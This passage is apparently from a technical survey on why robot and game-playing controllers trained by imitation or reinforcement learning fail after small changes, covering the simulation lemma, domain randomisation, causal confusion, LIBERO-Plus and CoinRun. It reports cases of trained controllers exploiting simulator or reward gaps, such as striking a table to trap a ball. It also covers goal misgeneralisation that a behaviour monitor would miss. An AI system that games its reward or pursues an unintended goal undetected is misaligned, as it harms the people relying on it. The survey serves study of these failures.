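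In reinforcement learning, the controller generates its own training runs, as in DAgger, but learns from a reward instead of an expert's labels. By the end of training, it has practised in nearly the same states it will meet in use, as long as the environment stays the same.

For a single environment and a controller without randomness, the objective also equals

$$J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi}(s)\,r(s,\pi(s)),$$

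where $d^{\pi}(s)$ is the discounted share of time that the controller spends in state $s$. A state that it never reaches has weight zero. The network still outputs some action there, but nothing in training has influenced whether that action is any good. The same is true of any environment that $\mu$ leaves out.

### A slightly inaccurate simulator

The real machine is always such an environment if the controller trained only in simulation. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits how much return a controller can lose in the move. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it as

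$$|V-\hat V|\le\frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

$V$ is the expected return of a controller on the real machine, and $\hat V$ is its expected return in the simulator. The simulator's reward is wrong by at most $\varepsilon_R$ per step. $\varepsilon_T$ is the largest error in the simulator's next-state probabilities, measured by summing the absolute differences over all possible next states. This sum counts misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it is surplus, so a simulator that sends 1% of the probability to the wrong next state at every step has $\varepsilon_T = 0.02$.

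With exact rewards and a discount of 0.99, the bound is

$$\frac{0.99\times 0.02}{2\times 0.01^2}=99,$$

out of a maximum return of 100. A controller that earns 99 in the simulator could earn nothing on the real machine without contradicting the lemma.

Part of this gap comes from a loose proof. The usual derivation adds a fresh 1% error at every step, which eventually amounts to more than all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the real and the simulated distribution of states. At least 99% of the overlap survives each step, so at least $0.99^t$ of it remains after $t$ steps. Summing over a run gives

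$$|V-\hat V|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon_T/2)},$$

which is about 50 in the example. They also show that no smaller bound can hold in general. Suppose that a simulated robot stays upright for ever and earns 1 at each step, while the real one has a 1% chance per step of slipping and never getting up. The returns are 100 and about 50.

| Discount | Probability misplaced per step | Maximum return | Original lemma | Tight bound |
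|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 0.01% | 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.999 | 1% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

Lobel and Parr show that the best controller in the simulator can fall short of the best controller for the real machine by up to twice the bound, which is again nearly the whole return in the 0.99 example. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress has to come from fitting the simulator better, because a sharper analysis would gain little.

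The lemma is also poorly suited to machines with continuous states. If the simulator predicts a joint angle of 3.001 degrees and the real joint moves to exactly 3, the two distributions do not overlap, and $\varepsilon_T$ takes its maximum value of 2. As with continuous actions in imitation learning, the effect of a small difference depends on whether the machine under control damps or amplifies it. *Task-Relevant Feature-Dynamics Fidelity Enables Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Ultrasound Scanning* (2026) analyses this close to the robot's target. Convergence in the simulator no longer guarantees convergence in reality once the mismatch raises the real system's contraction factor to 1 or above. The toy machine with the reversed motor is an extreme case.

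### Training can exploit the simulator's errors

The simulation lemma compares one fixed controller in two environments. Training searches through many controllers for the one with the highest simulated return, so it favours any controller that benefits from the simulator's errors. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (Yu, Huey et al., 2026) illustrates this with a robot arm reaching for a lightbulb. A barrier blocks the direct route in reality but is missing from the simulator. The controller trained by reinforcement learning takes the direct route and drives the real arm into the barrier.

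They then measured the effect on a multi-fingered robot hand in eight tasks. They took a controller trained on real demonstrations and trained it further in simulation, with no constraint on how far it could change. Average success in the simulator rose from 1.8% to 61.8%, while success on the real robot fell from 37.8% to 17.8%. When screwing in a lightbulb, the retrained controller succeeded in 99.8% of simulated runs. On the real robot it succeeded in three of eight runs, and it twisted so hard that it pulled the stand off the table.

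Each task had only 8 to 24 real trials, so the individual figures are rough. The averages still show that a simulated score can be too low as well as too high, because the original controller did far better on the robot than in the simulator. Yu and colleagues attribute low simulated scores partly to the wide range of conditions they simulated.

### States that training never reached

A controller can perform very well without any practice in some of the situations it may face, as the racing drone Swift shows. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) trained Swift's control network on 100 million simulated steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation, and then refined it using data from about 50 seconds of real flight. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions.

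Each simulated run ended as soon as the drone hit a gate or left a set volume of space. New runs began at a random gate, close to a state the drone had been in when it passed that gate before. The network therefore got a lot of practice at fast flight but none at flying after a collision. Kaufmann and colleagues say they did not train Swift to recover after a crash. Human pilots can hit something at full speed and carry on if the drone still works.

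Swift lost 10 races, four through a collision with the opponent and four through a collision with a gate. The network's inputs described the drone's own motion, the next gate and the previous command, but not the other drone, so no amount of training could have taught it to avoid an opponent. It is not clear from the account of the races which drone was to blame for each collision between them, so those four losses only suggest that the missing input mattered.

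A controller can also lose a skill during training. Yu and colleagues found that after their controller had learned to grasp an object reliably at the first attempt, it rarely encountered failed grasps in training and began to lose the ability to recover from them. They responded by randomly knocking the simulated object out of place after contact. Training without these artificial failures lowered real-world success only from 100% to 95%, a difference that means little with about 20 trials per task. The robot did recover less reliably from missed grasps, but this barely affected the success rate because most trials needed no recovery.

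Starting simulated runs from a wider range of states is a partial remedy, like adding noise to an expert's commands. Someone still has to choose those states, and the simulator has to model them, which for a crashed drone could mean modelling a bent propeller.

### Several goals that earn the same reward

Training compares controllers only by the reward they collect, so it cannot distinguish two goals that earned the same reward in every training run. Suppose a delivery robot's charging station always stands beside a red door during training. A controller that heads for the station and one that heads for the red door earn the same reward until someone moves the station. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, allow for such cases by letting new environments differ from the training ones in their rewards as well as their physics. In the video game CoinRun,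 agents that had always found the coin at the end of the level kept running to the end after researchers moved the coin.

A reward can also leave out things its designer took for granted. In one task set by Yu and colleagues, the robot had to push a ball into a small goal. The reward depended on where the ball ended up, with light penalties for fast or abrupt joint motion. Unconstrained training produced a controller that struck the table hard with the robot's hand to trap the ball. The controller scored 91.1% in the simulator and 20% in reality, and it was unsafe for the hardware.

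More training in the same environments does not help, because both goals earn the same reward there. Training has to include environments where the two goals earn different rewards. A monitor that looks for erratic motion might miss the problem, since the delivery robot would drive smoothly to the wrong place.

### Learning from a fixed log

Offline reinforcement learning gives up the main protection against policy-induced shift, because the controller never acts during training. Many offline methods learn a value $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. For each recorded step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the training program moves the estimate towards

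$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

The maximum ranges over all possible actions, including those that nobody tried in state $s'$. The network has to extrapolate the values of untried actions, and the maximum tends to select the action whose value is most overestimated. Suppose the log contains one good action worth 8, and 20 untried actions are each worth 5. If the estimates for the untried actions have random errors with a standard deviation of 3, the highest estimate will be about 10.6 on average. The controller then prefers a bad action to the good one, and the inflated value spreads to earlier states through the formula. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the controller would try the action, and the resulting reward would correct the estimate.

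*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls this extrapolation error and notes that value estimates can be arbitrarily poor where the log has no corresponding transitions, although they can be accurate where it does. The paper's remedy, batch-constrained learning, uses a generative model to propose actions similar to those in the data and chooses only among these. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested several algorithms on Atari games with data from a single controller. The existing offline methods did worse than both an ordinary learner that could act in the games and the controller that had supplied the data. A batch-constrained method did best of the offline ones.

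These results are old, and offline methods have since improved, but they still have to stay near the data. The exponential lower bound for imitation on continuous machines also applies to offline reinforcement learning.

Yu and colleagues apply a similar constraint to training in a simulator. They freeze the controller that learned from real demonstrations and use reinforcement learning to choose only the random input from which it generates an action, plus a small correction. Training can then favour the faster and more precise actions that the original controller could already produce, but is unlikely to add new ones that work only in the simulator. Real-world success rose from 37.8% to 89.9%. However, the original controller also limits what training can add. One that had learned to grasp cups never learned to pinch a carrot, because pinching was not among the actions it could already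 produce.

### Why a fully observed task becomes partly observed

A controller can fail in a new environment even if the simulator is accurate and the new environment comes from the same distribution as the training ones. Ghosh and colleagues trace this to the limited number of training environments. They imagine a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map, which always shows the right enclosure. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training on reward favours the map. But it may misread the map in a new zoo, and if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows would have been better.

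The map contains all the information the robot needs, so formally the task is fully observed. But the training zoos do not determine how to read every possible map. Many different rules for reading maps fit the training data, and the robot cannot tell which of them holds in the new zoo. Ghosh and colleagues treat the correct rule as a hidden part of the state. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the training evidence, the expected return in use is

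$$\mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M\mid\mathcal{D})}\left[J_M(\pi)\right],$$

an average over all the environments $M$ that are still possible given $\mathcal{D}$. They call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of a task in which the controller cannot see the whole state. The equation assumes that the probabilities over environments were right to begin with.

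They also turn image classification into a task with repeated attempts. The controller guesses which of ten labels fits a picture of a piece of clothing, losing 1 point for each wrong guess, and keeps guessing until it is right. A controller that always repeats its first guess never loses a point on the training pictures, but on new pictures it repeats any mistake forever. If its first guess is wrong on 20% of new pictures and the discount factor is 0.99, its expected loss is 20 points per picture. A controller that makes the same first guesses but rules out each wrong answer makes at most nine mistakes per picture, so it loses at most 1.8 points on average. Both controllers have the same training score, so the training objective doesn't favour the better one.

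A controller without memory cannot rule out labels it has already tried, so its best strategy is to guess at random, choosing each label in proportion to the square root of its probability of being correct. If two labels have probabilities of 90% and 10%, the controller should choose them 75% and 25% of the time. General-purpose randomness cannot replace this strategy, because the right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the controller should be in each case.

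Ghosh and colleagues prove that a controller that is optimal in one of the possible environments can perform arbitrarily worse across the whole set than the best controller for that set. The best controller for the set may even take actions that are not optimal in any of the environments. In a test on computer-generated mazes with only 50 training levels, a standard algorithm's score on new levels fell during training and ended below that of the untrained network. Their method, which they describe as a crude approximation to the ideal, avoided this decline by training four controllers on different subsets of the levels and penalising disagreement between them.

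For a robot, repeating a wrong guess could mean closing the gripper in the same empty spot again and again. A monitor that detects the failed grasp and triggers a different approach would supply some of the adaptation the controller lacks.

### Domain randomisation

The most common reply to these problems is domain randomisation, which means varying the simulator's parameters during training. Before each run the program draws a new set of parameters $\xi$, such as masses, friction and sensor noise, from a distribution $\nu$. In the notation of Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, the goal is the controller

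$$\pi_{\text{DR}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\nu}\left[V^{\pi}_{\xi}\right],$$

where $V^{\pi}_{\xi}$ is the expected return in the simulator with parameters $\xi$. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes the aim as making the range of simulated environments so broad that the real world falls inside it.

An engineer might vary the simulated car's tyre friction between dry-road and wet-road values, and its camera angle by up to three degrees. A camera knocked two degrees out of line is then no longer a new situation, but fog still is, because the engineer did not include it in the simulation. A controller with memory can also infer the friction from how the car responds and adjust its driving, which is the kind of adaptation that Ghosh and colleagues call for.

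Widening the ranges of the simulator's parameters does not solve this, because a simulator can draw a million values of friction without ever producing the barrier in front of the lightbulb. *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026), a study of robots that catch objects, divides the possible loss into a part due to sampling too few variations, which shrinks as more are sampled, and a part due to physics that the simulator cannot represent, which more sampling does not reduce.

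Yu and colleagues randomised both object positions and physical parameters in the training that made their robot worse. Kaufmann and colleagues tested a domain-randomised racing controller in simulations with realistic sensor noise, more accurate aerodynamics or both, and it could not complete a lap in any of them. Swift completed all of them, but it had the benefit of measurements from real flights. When Kaufmann and colleagues made the comparison fairer by giving the other methods the same noise model, their completion rates improved, but only Swift finished reliably.

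The method also optimises an average, so a controller can do badly in rare conditions. If one simulated road in a hundred is icy, complete failure on ice lowers the average return by at most 1% of the maximum, and driving cautiously everywhere may lower it more. *SPiDR* (2025) notes that randomisation does not guarantee safety in the real environment. It adds a penalty that grows with the disagreement between the randomised simulators, so that the controller avoids states where their predictions are uncertain. This guarantees safety, but only if the set of simulators is close enough to reality.

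### What theory guarantees about transfer

The existing theorems on domain randomisation rest on a similar assumption. Fickinger and colleagues restate a result by Chen and co-workers from 2022 for $M$ candidate simulators that are clearly distinguishable, one of which matches reality exactly. For runs of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the loss compared with the best possible controller is of order

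$$M^3\log(MH).$$

Ignoring constants, this bound is about 9,200 for 10 simulators and 1,000 steps, which is uninformative because no controller can lose more than 1,000. With 100,000 steps, it is about 13,800 out of a possible 100,000, which is somewhat informative. A controller with memory needs time to find out which simulator it is in, and that time matters less over a long run.

Fickinger and colleagues study a version that first fits the distribution of parameters to recordings from the real machine. They prove that the fitted distribution converges to the true parameters as the amount of recorded data grows. The proof requires that some setting of the simulator's parameters matches the real machine, that the data can identify this setting, and that the simulator gives every recorded transition a positive probability. A barrier that the simulator doesn't model violates the first condition.

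Guarantees are even harder to obtain for robots with continuous actions. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) reports that all the bounds its authors know of for domain randomisation require at least a finite set of actions. *Learning When to Stop* lists a 2025 result on the method's efficiency for linear systems, which can have continuous actions but exclude collisions and most kinds of friction. For driving, *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) gives a guarantee that depends on limits to three errors: the error in labelling the camera image, the error in following the commanded path, and the gap between real and training observations, which fog would change.

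*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) avoids assumptions about the simulator by testing each new controller on real data before it acts. The method needs recorded runs from a controller that already operates safely, and it weights each run by how much more or less likely the new controller would have been to produce it. If the old controller brakes with probability 0.2 in some state and the new one would brake with probability 0.4, braking there doubles the run's weight. These ratios are multiplied over the whole run, and the weighted average of the recorded costs estimates the new controller's cost. The new controller replaces the old one only if an upper confidence limit on that cost is below the permitted level.

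With repeated updates, the small chance of a wrong approval in each test adds up. Tangri and Calliess therefore cap the total chance at, say, 5% and divide it among all future tests. In the simplest schedule, the first test gets half of the total, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth, and the shares never add up to more than the total. A poor simulator leads to more rejected candidates and increases the need for data, but it does not weaken the guarantee.

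This works only if the new controller stays close to the old one. If the ratio is 1.1 at each of 100 steps, the run has a weight of about 13,800, and a few such runs dominate the estimate. The method caps the weights, but when the cap takes effect, the estimated cost can be too low. The test also limits only the average cost, so a controller can pass and still have some very bad runs. The recordings describe the environment as it was when the old controller was operating. If a heavier load or a new kind of weather arrives after the test, the guarantee no longer holds, and the test cannot detect this.

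## Controlled experiments: how each method fails and how the two compare

The theorems on imitation and reinforcement learning describe what can go wrong under stated assumptions. In a controlled experiment, researchers change one thing about a trained controller's task, such as the camera angle, and count how often the controller still succeeds. Most of these experiments use simulators or video games, where researchers can repeat a task thousands of times and hold everything else fixed.

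### Causal confusion

A network trained by behaviour cloning can drive worse when its input contains more information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) explains why with an example of two networks trained on the same recordings of a human driver. The first network receives images of the road and the dashboard, and the second receives the same images with the dashboard masked. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The first network learns to brake when the light is on, while the second has to learn from the pedestrians and cars ahead.

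The light predicts braking very well in the recordings. Suppose the driver brakes for two seconds at a time and the network makes 25 decisions a second, one per frame. Each stretch of braking then has 50 frames, and the light is already on in 49 of them. A network that brakes whenever the light is on gets 98% of these frames right without using the view of the road. It misses only the first frame, in which the driver saw a reason to brake. When this network drives, it never brakes, because the light comes on only after the car has started braking.

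Causal confusion means relying on something that accompanies the expert's action instead of what causes it. Write $X_t$ for the observation at time $t$ and $A_t$ for the expert's action. Behaviour cloning fits $p(A_t\mid X_t)$, the distribution of the expert's actions when $X_t$ appears in the recordings. In use, the network needs $p(A_t\mid do(X_t))$, the distribution of actions the expert would take if someone set $X_t$ from outside. If a mechanic wired the light to stay on, a good driver would ignore it, so the light has no effect on $p(A_t\mid do(X_t))$ even though it strongly affects $p(A_t\mid X_t)$.

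De Haan and colleagues used the car only as an illustration. They ran their experiments on MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and on three Atari games. In each task they trained two networks of the same design on the same demonstrations. One network also received the expert's previous action, which in the Atari games appeared as a number in the corner of the screen. Both networks predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but the one that received the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the other or never caught up. In Pong it scored lower than the other network despite having a lower prediction error.

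Because everything else was equal, the extra input must have caused the difference. The experiment is little evidence of how often ordinary camera images contain such a cue, since the researchers added this one. A 2019 comparison by Wang and co-workers, which de Haan and colleagues reproduce, is somewhat more realistic. Networks learned to drive in the video game GTA V with or without a record of the car's recent path. Those with the record predicted held-out actions better (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99; lower is better), but when driving they covered about half the distance and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 on average against 3.4, though the counts varied widely).

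The paper's remedy is to train one network that can work with any of its inputs switched off, then try different selections of inputs in the environment. Because $n$ inputs give $2^n$ possible selections, the method fits a simple model of how much each input contributes to the total reward and keeps the inputs that help. On MountainCar and Hopper, this recovered most of the lost performance within tens of runs. Asking an expert for labels was an alternative in those two environments but did not work in the Atari games. DAgger can also help, but it needed hundreds of labels on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper for a similar result. All of these remedies need a reward or an expert to query, and plain behaviour cloning has neither.

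More recordings may not be enough. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (*ChauffeurNet*, 2018) found that 30 million examples did not teach a cloned driving network to handle complex situations. They added altered versions of the expert's driving, some of which ended in a collision or off the road, and penalised those outcomes during training. The resulting network drove a real car. These penalties gave the network information about consequences, which the cloning formula leaves out, and were a step towards training on reward.

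These networks are old and small by current standards. It is unclear whether large-scale training on varied data has removed such shortcuts from newer controllers.

### Tests that are too easy to fail

Some popular tests could not have revealed a shortcut because their conditions barely differ from training. In *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025) controlled Hopper with a program that looked up the most similar recorded state and repeated the expert's action from that state. The program scored 3,530 and the expert scored 3,536. On MountainCar, they replayed a single recorded sequence of commands without observing the car's state. This averaged −104.9 over 100 runs, better than the −110 at which the task counts as solved.

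They then built a test in which replay should fail. The controller receives an image of a 5-by-5 maze and has to move from the lower left corner to the upper right. The training, validation and test sets have 100 mazes each, and the software ensures that no maze appears in more than one set. After long training, a cloned network solved every training maze but only 34% of the test mazes. A stronger image network also solved every training maze, and 53% of the test mazes.

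DAgger could ask the expert for the best move in any position, but only in the training mazes. It solved 57% of the training mazes and 4% of the test mazes, while behaviour cloning solved 37% and 2% in a run of the same length. These runs were a tenth as long as the long behaviour cloning run, so their results are not directly comparable with it. The expert's extra labels helped the network in the training mazes but made almost no difference in new ones, as one would expect of a remedy for policy-induced shift.

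### LIBERO-Plus: changing one thing at a time

LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves objects such as bowls and soup cans. Many vision-language-action models succeed in more than 95% of runs. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such models after changing one of seven things: the camera, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise or the layout of the objects. The table gives the success rates in per cent for five of the models.

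| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Lighting | Background | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 34.3 |
| RIPT-VLA (further trained by reinforcement learning) | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 76.5 |

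The models score almost the same in the first column but differ greatly in the others. UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT are two points apart on the unchanged tasks, but 55 points apart after a change of camera.

Fei and colleagues call the perturbations modest, but only some of them are. They turned the camera by 2 to 10 degrees, moved it up to twice as far away, or shifted it around the scene within cones of 15 to 75 degrees. An accidental bump could cause a 2-degree turn, but a 75-degree shift amounts to reinstalling the camera somewhere else. The average for "camera" covers both, so it is a poor estimate of the effect of a small bump.

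Follow-up tests showed that the models relied heavily on the wrist camera, which moves with the gripper. When the researchers blacked out the main camera and left the wrist camera on, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of runs. With both cameras black, success fell to nearly zero. The models' resistance to changes in lighting therefore came partly from the wrist camera, whose close-up view changed little.

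Adding unfamiliar objects to the scene reduced the performance of several models only slightly, but moving the target object reduced it much more. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had learned where the object usually is. This fits the results, but moving the object also changes the arm movement required, so finding the object may not be the only difficulty.

Rewording the instruction lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success only to 81.5%, but this may not mean that it understands paraphrases, because in one group of tasks it did about as well with no instruction at all. When the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell to nearly zero and the robots tended to go for the original object. The scene alone had been enough to predict the right action during training, so training did little to make the network use the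 instruction. Low prediction error hid this problem, as it had with the brake light.

Changes can also make each other worse. If one change leaves 80% of normal success and another leaves 70%, both together would leave 56% if their effects were independent. In about 2,000 trials per combination with OpenVLA-OFT, pairs of changes consistently reduced success more than independent effects would. A robot that moves to another room gets new light, a new background and a slightly different camera position at once, so tests of single changes may overestimate its success there.

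### What more training and newer models changed

Fei and colleagues also trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes. Success after camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success from new starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The same software generated the training and test variations, so the camera result shows that a network can learn to handle a kind of change included in its training, but not that it would handle a kind that was left out.

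Models from 2026 do better on the final benchmark, which has 10,030 variations. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 96.75% on the original tasks and 80.03% across all the variations for a model with no extra training on the variations. The table compares it with the models in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) and *ΔWAM* (2026), again in per cent. The figures for OpenVLA-OFT differ slightly from those above because the final benchmark uses a different selection of variations.

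| Model | Camera | Starting pose | Lighting | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.4 | 31.9 | 88.7 | 74.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT trained on altered scenes | 92.8 | 30.3 | 94.9 | 77.6 |
| Model in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* | 69.7 | 66.0 | 98.3 | 82.1 |
| Model in *RoboSeed* | 65.7 | 60.8 | 94.9 | 79.1 |
| Model in *ΔWAM* | 60.9 | 96.2 | 86.8 | 58.4 |

Most models failed in 2025 when the starting pose changed, but this is no longer a general weakness. The model that handles a changed starting pose best has the lowest score for changes in layout. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), changes in lighting, background and image noise each lower one model's score by less than two points, but the model succeeds in only 9.8% of runs after a camera change. Because robustness to one change doesn't predict robustness to another, an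 engineer has to test each model separately.

Liu, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *VLS* that a robot that fails after such a change rarely lacks the necessary skill, and that imitation ties skills too closely to the layouts in the demonstrations. They kept a trained controller's weights fixed and had a vision-language model write a formula that scores proposed movements in the new scene. The gradient of that score steers the controller while it generates its actions. This improved success by up to 31 percentage points on one set of tasks and by up to 13% on a modified version of LIBERO, so at least some of the lost performance was recoverable without teaching the robot new movements. The results don't establish that missing skills are rare, because other failures remained.

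### CoinRun: competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A robot that fetches soup when asked for tomato sauce does the wrong task well. Reinforcement learning can produce the same kind of failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the character started on the left and the coin was always against the wall at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to a random reachable place in the test levels, the agents generally ignored it and kept running to the end.

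An agent in this experiment can fail by dying or getting stuck, or it can play skilfully but pursue the wrong goal, avoiding every enemy, going past the coin and reaching the far wall. The researchers called the second failure goal misgeneralisation. It became less common as they varied the coin's position more during training.

The success rate alone can hide this. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repeat with 100,000 training levels and 200 million steps, in which the agent got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, presumably because many coins lay in its path. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have gained the other 3.6 points simply by avoiding hazards better, so its success rate is weak evidence that it was trying to get coins. The paper promotes its own remedy, but the baseline is useful whether or not that remedy works.

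*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment independently and found that a small change in training prevented the failure. An agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level later collected them anywhere in the level. But a designer has no reason to make this change without first noticing that the coin and the wall always appear together.

An agent with the wrong goal is hard to distinguish from a good one by its behaviour, because both goals call for the same actions most of the time. Until they reach the coin, an agent seeking the coin and an agent seeking the wall both run right and avoid enemies. The wall-seeking agent then passes the coin and continues as smoothly as it did in training. The network may not be uncertain about its actions, since running to the wall has always earned a reward. Its input is slightly unusual, but so is almost every input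 in a game that constantly generates new levels.

A monitor would therefore have to check whether the agent has collected the coin, which requires measuring the intended result independently of the controller. The reward provides this measurement during training, but a deployed machine often has no such signal. The check may also come too late, because the error becomes visible only after the agent has missed the coin.

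The CoinRun results come from small networks in a video game, so they cannot show how often robots learn a wrong goal. The soup experiment shows that the problem is not specific to reinforcement learning. Whenever two explanations fit all the training data equally well, a network may learn the wrong one, whether it is trained on rewards or demonstrations.

### The same robot arm trained both ways

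Most of these experiments test one training method at a time, so they do not show which is more robust. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on a single task, in which a simulated arm has to put an object on a plate. Both controllers were versions of OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model with about seven billion weights that receives one camera image and an instruction at each step. During training, the researchers varied the table's appearance, the object and the positions of the object and plate.

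The imitation controller was trained on 16,000 demonstrations from a motion-planning program. Increasing the number to as many as 64,000 brought no further improvement. The reinforcement-learning controller was trained in the simulator, with a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1.0 for placing it. The training algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much the controller can change in one update. PPO did better than two algorithms common in training language models, so the results may not hold for every kind of reinforcement learning.

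The researchers then tested both controllers under 15 changed conditions. Vision tests used new tables or laid textures over the image. Semantic tests used new objects, plates or wordings, or put extra objects on the table. Execution tests used new object positions or starting poses, or moved the object partway through the run. The averages below are calculated from the paper's results for each test.

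| Condition | Imitation: success | Reinforcement learning: success | Imitation: share of normal success kept | Reinforcement learning: share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 78% | 94% | – | – |
| Vision (5 tests) | 64% | 77% | 82% | 82% |
| Semantics (7 tests) | 54% | 73% | 69% | 78% |
| Execution (3 tests) | 40% | 78% | 51% | 83% |
| All 15 tests | 55% | 75% | 70% | 80% |

Reinforcement learning led by about 16 points in familiar conditions and by about 21 points across the changed conditions, so most of its overall advantage was present before anything changed. In the vision tests, both controllers lost the same share of their normal success. Liu and colleagues describe the two as on a par in these tests, which is true of the relative loss, but the reinforcement-learning controller still succeeded more often.

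The reinforcement-learning controller was more robust than the imitation controller in the execution tests. Both had always started from the same pose in training. From an unfamiliar pose, the reinforcement-learning controller succeeded in 80% of runs and the imitation controller in 34%. When the object jumped to a new place at the fifth step, the success rates were 75% and 29%. The imitation controller often continued as if the object had not moved. The motion planner that produced its demonstrations had never missed a grasp or lost an object, so they contained no examples of how to recover. The reinforcement-learning controller was trained to recover from its own failures, and its training runs covered a wider range of arm positions.

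The imitation controller also had trouble after a successful grasp. With unfamiliar objects, it grasped the object in 82% of runs but completed the task in only 45%. In one recorded example, it kept trying to grasp an object it was already holding. A monitor that checked only whether the gripper had closed on something would have missed this failure.

The experiment compares further imitation learning with reinforcement learning on top of imitation, because the reinforcement-learning controller also began as an imitation model. OpenVLA had learned from a large collection of robot demonstrations, and the researchers then trained it on 140 demonstrations of similar tasks before reinforcement learning began. The experiment also has no imitation baseline trained on demonstrations with disturbances and corrections. Zhang and colleagues' results on noisy demonstrations suggest that such data might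 have narrowed the gap in the execution tests.

### What the reproduction found

Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov repeated the training with the same benchmark and code in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026). They cite the original averages outside the training conditions as about 0.75 for reinforcement learning and 0.55 for imitation. Their own runs averaged 0.77 and 0.62.

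| Controller | As in training | Execution | Semantics | Vision | Average of changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| PPO, 1 million steps | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| PPO, 2 million steps | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| PPO started from the imitation controller, 1 million steps | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

The gap narrowed mainly because the imitation controller improved. Poyarkov and colleagues trained it on 2,000 demonstrations instead of 16,000 and stopped much earlier. The original baseline may have performed worse than imitation learning has to because it was trained too much on the planner's demonstrations. The difference almost disappeared in the vision tests, but reinforcement learning kept its large advantage in the execution tests, at 0.82 against 0.46.

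PPO's advantage also depends on the amount of training. After one million steps, its average was hardly better than imitation learning's, and it did worse in familiar conditions. Starting PPO from the trained imitation controller gave better results for vision and semantics at that point, but only 0.51 for execution, where the controller seems to have kept much of the imitation controller's weakness.

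This may help explain an apparent conflict with LIBERO-Plus. RIPT-VLA was trained further with reinforcement learning, yet it succeeded from only 36.7% of the changed starting poses, about the same as OpenVLA-OFT. A controller that already succeeds in nearly every training run gets almost the same reward each time, so further training changes it little. The tasks and the size of the changes also differed between the two benchmarks, and no experiment has separated these explanations. Still, a final stage of reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a controller is robust.

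Poyarkov and colleagues got better results by penalising PPO for choosing actions to which the imitation controller gave low probability, and gradually reducing the penalty to zero. After one million steps, this version scored 0.79 in the execution tests and 0.77 on average, about as well as plain PPO after two million. But they trained each version only once or twice, and both studies use one simulated task with one family of models. The large difference in the execution tests is more convincing than the differences of a few points elsewhere.

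### Hard driving scenes

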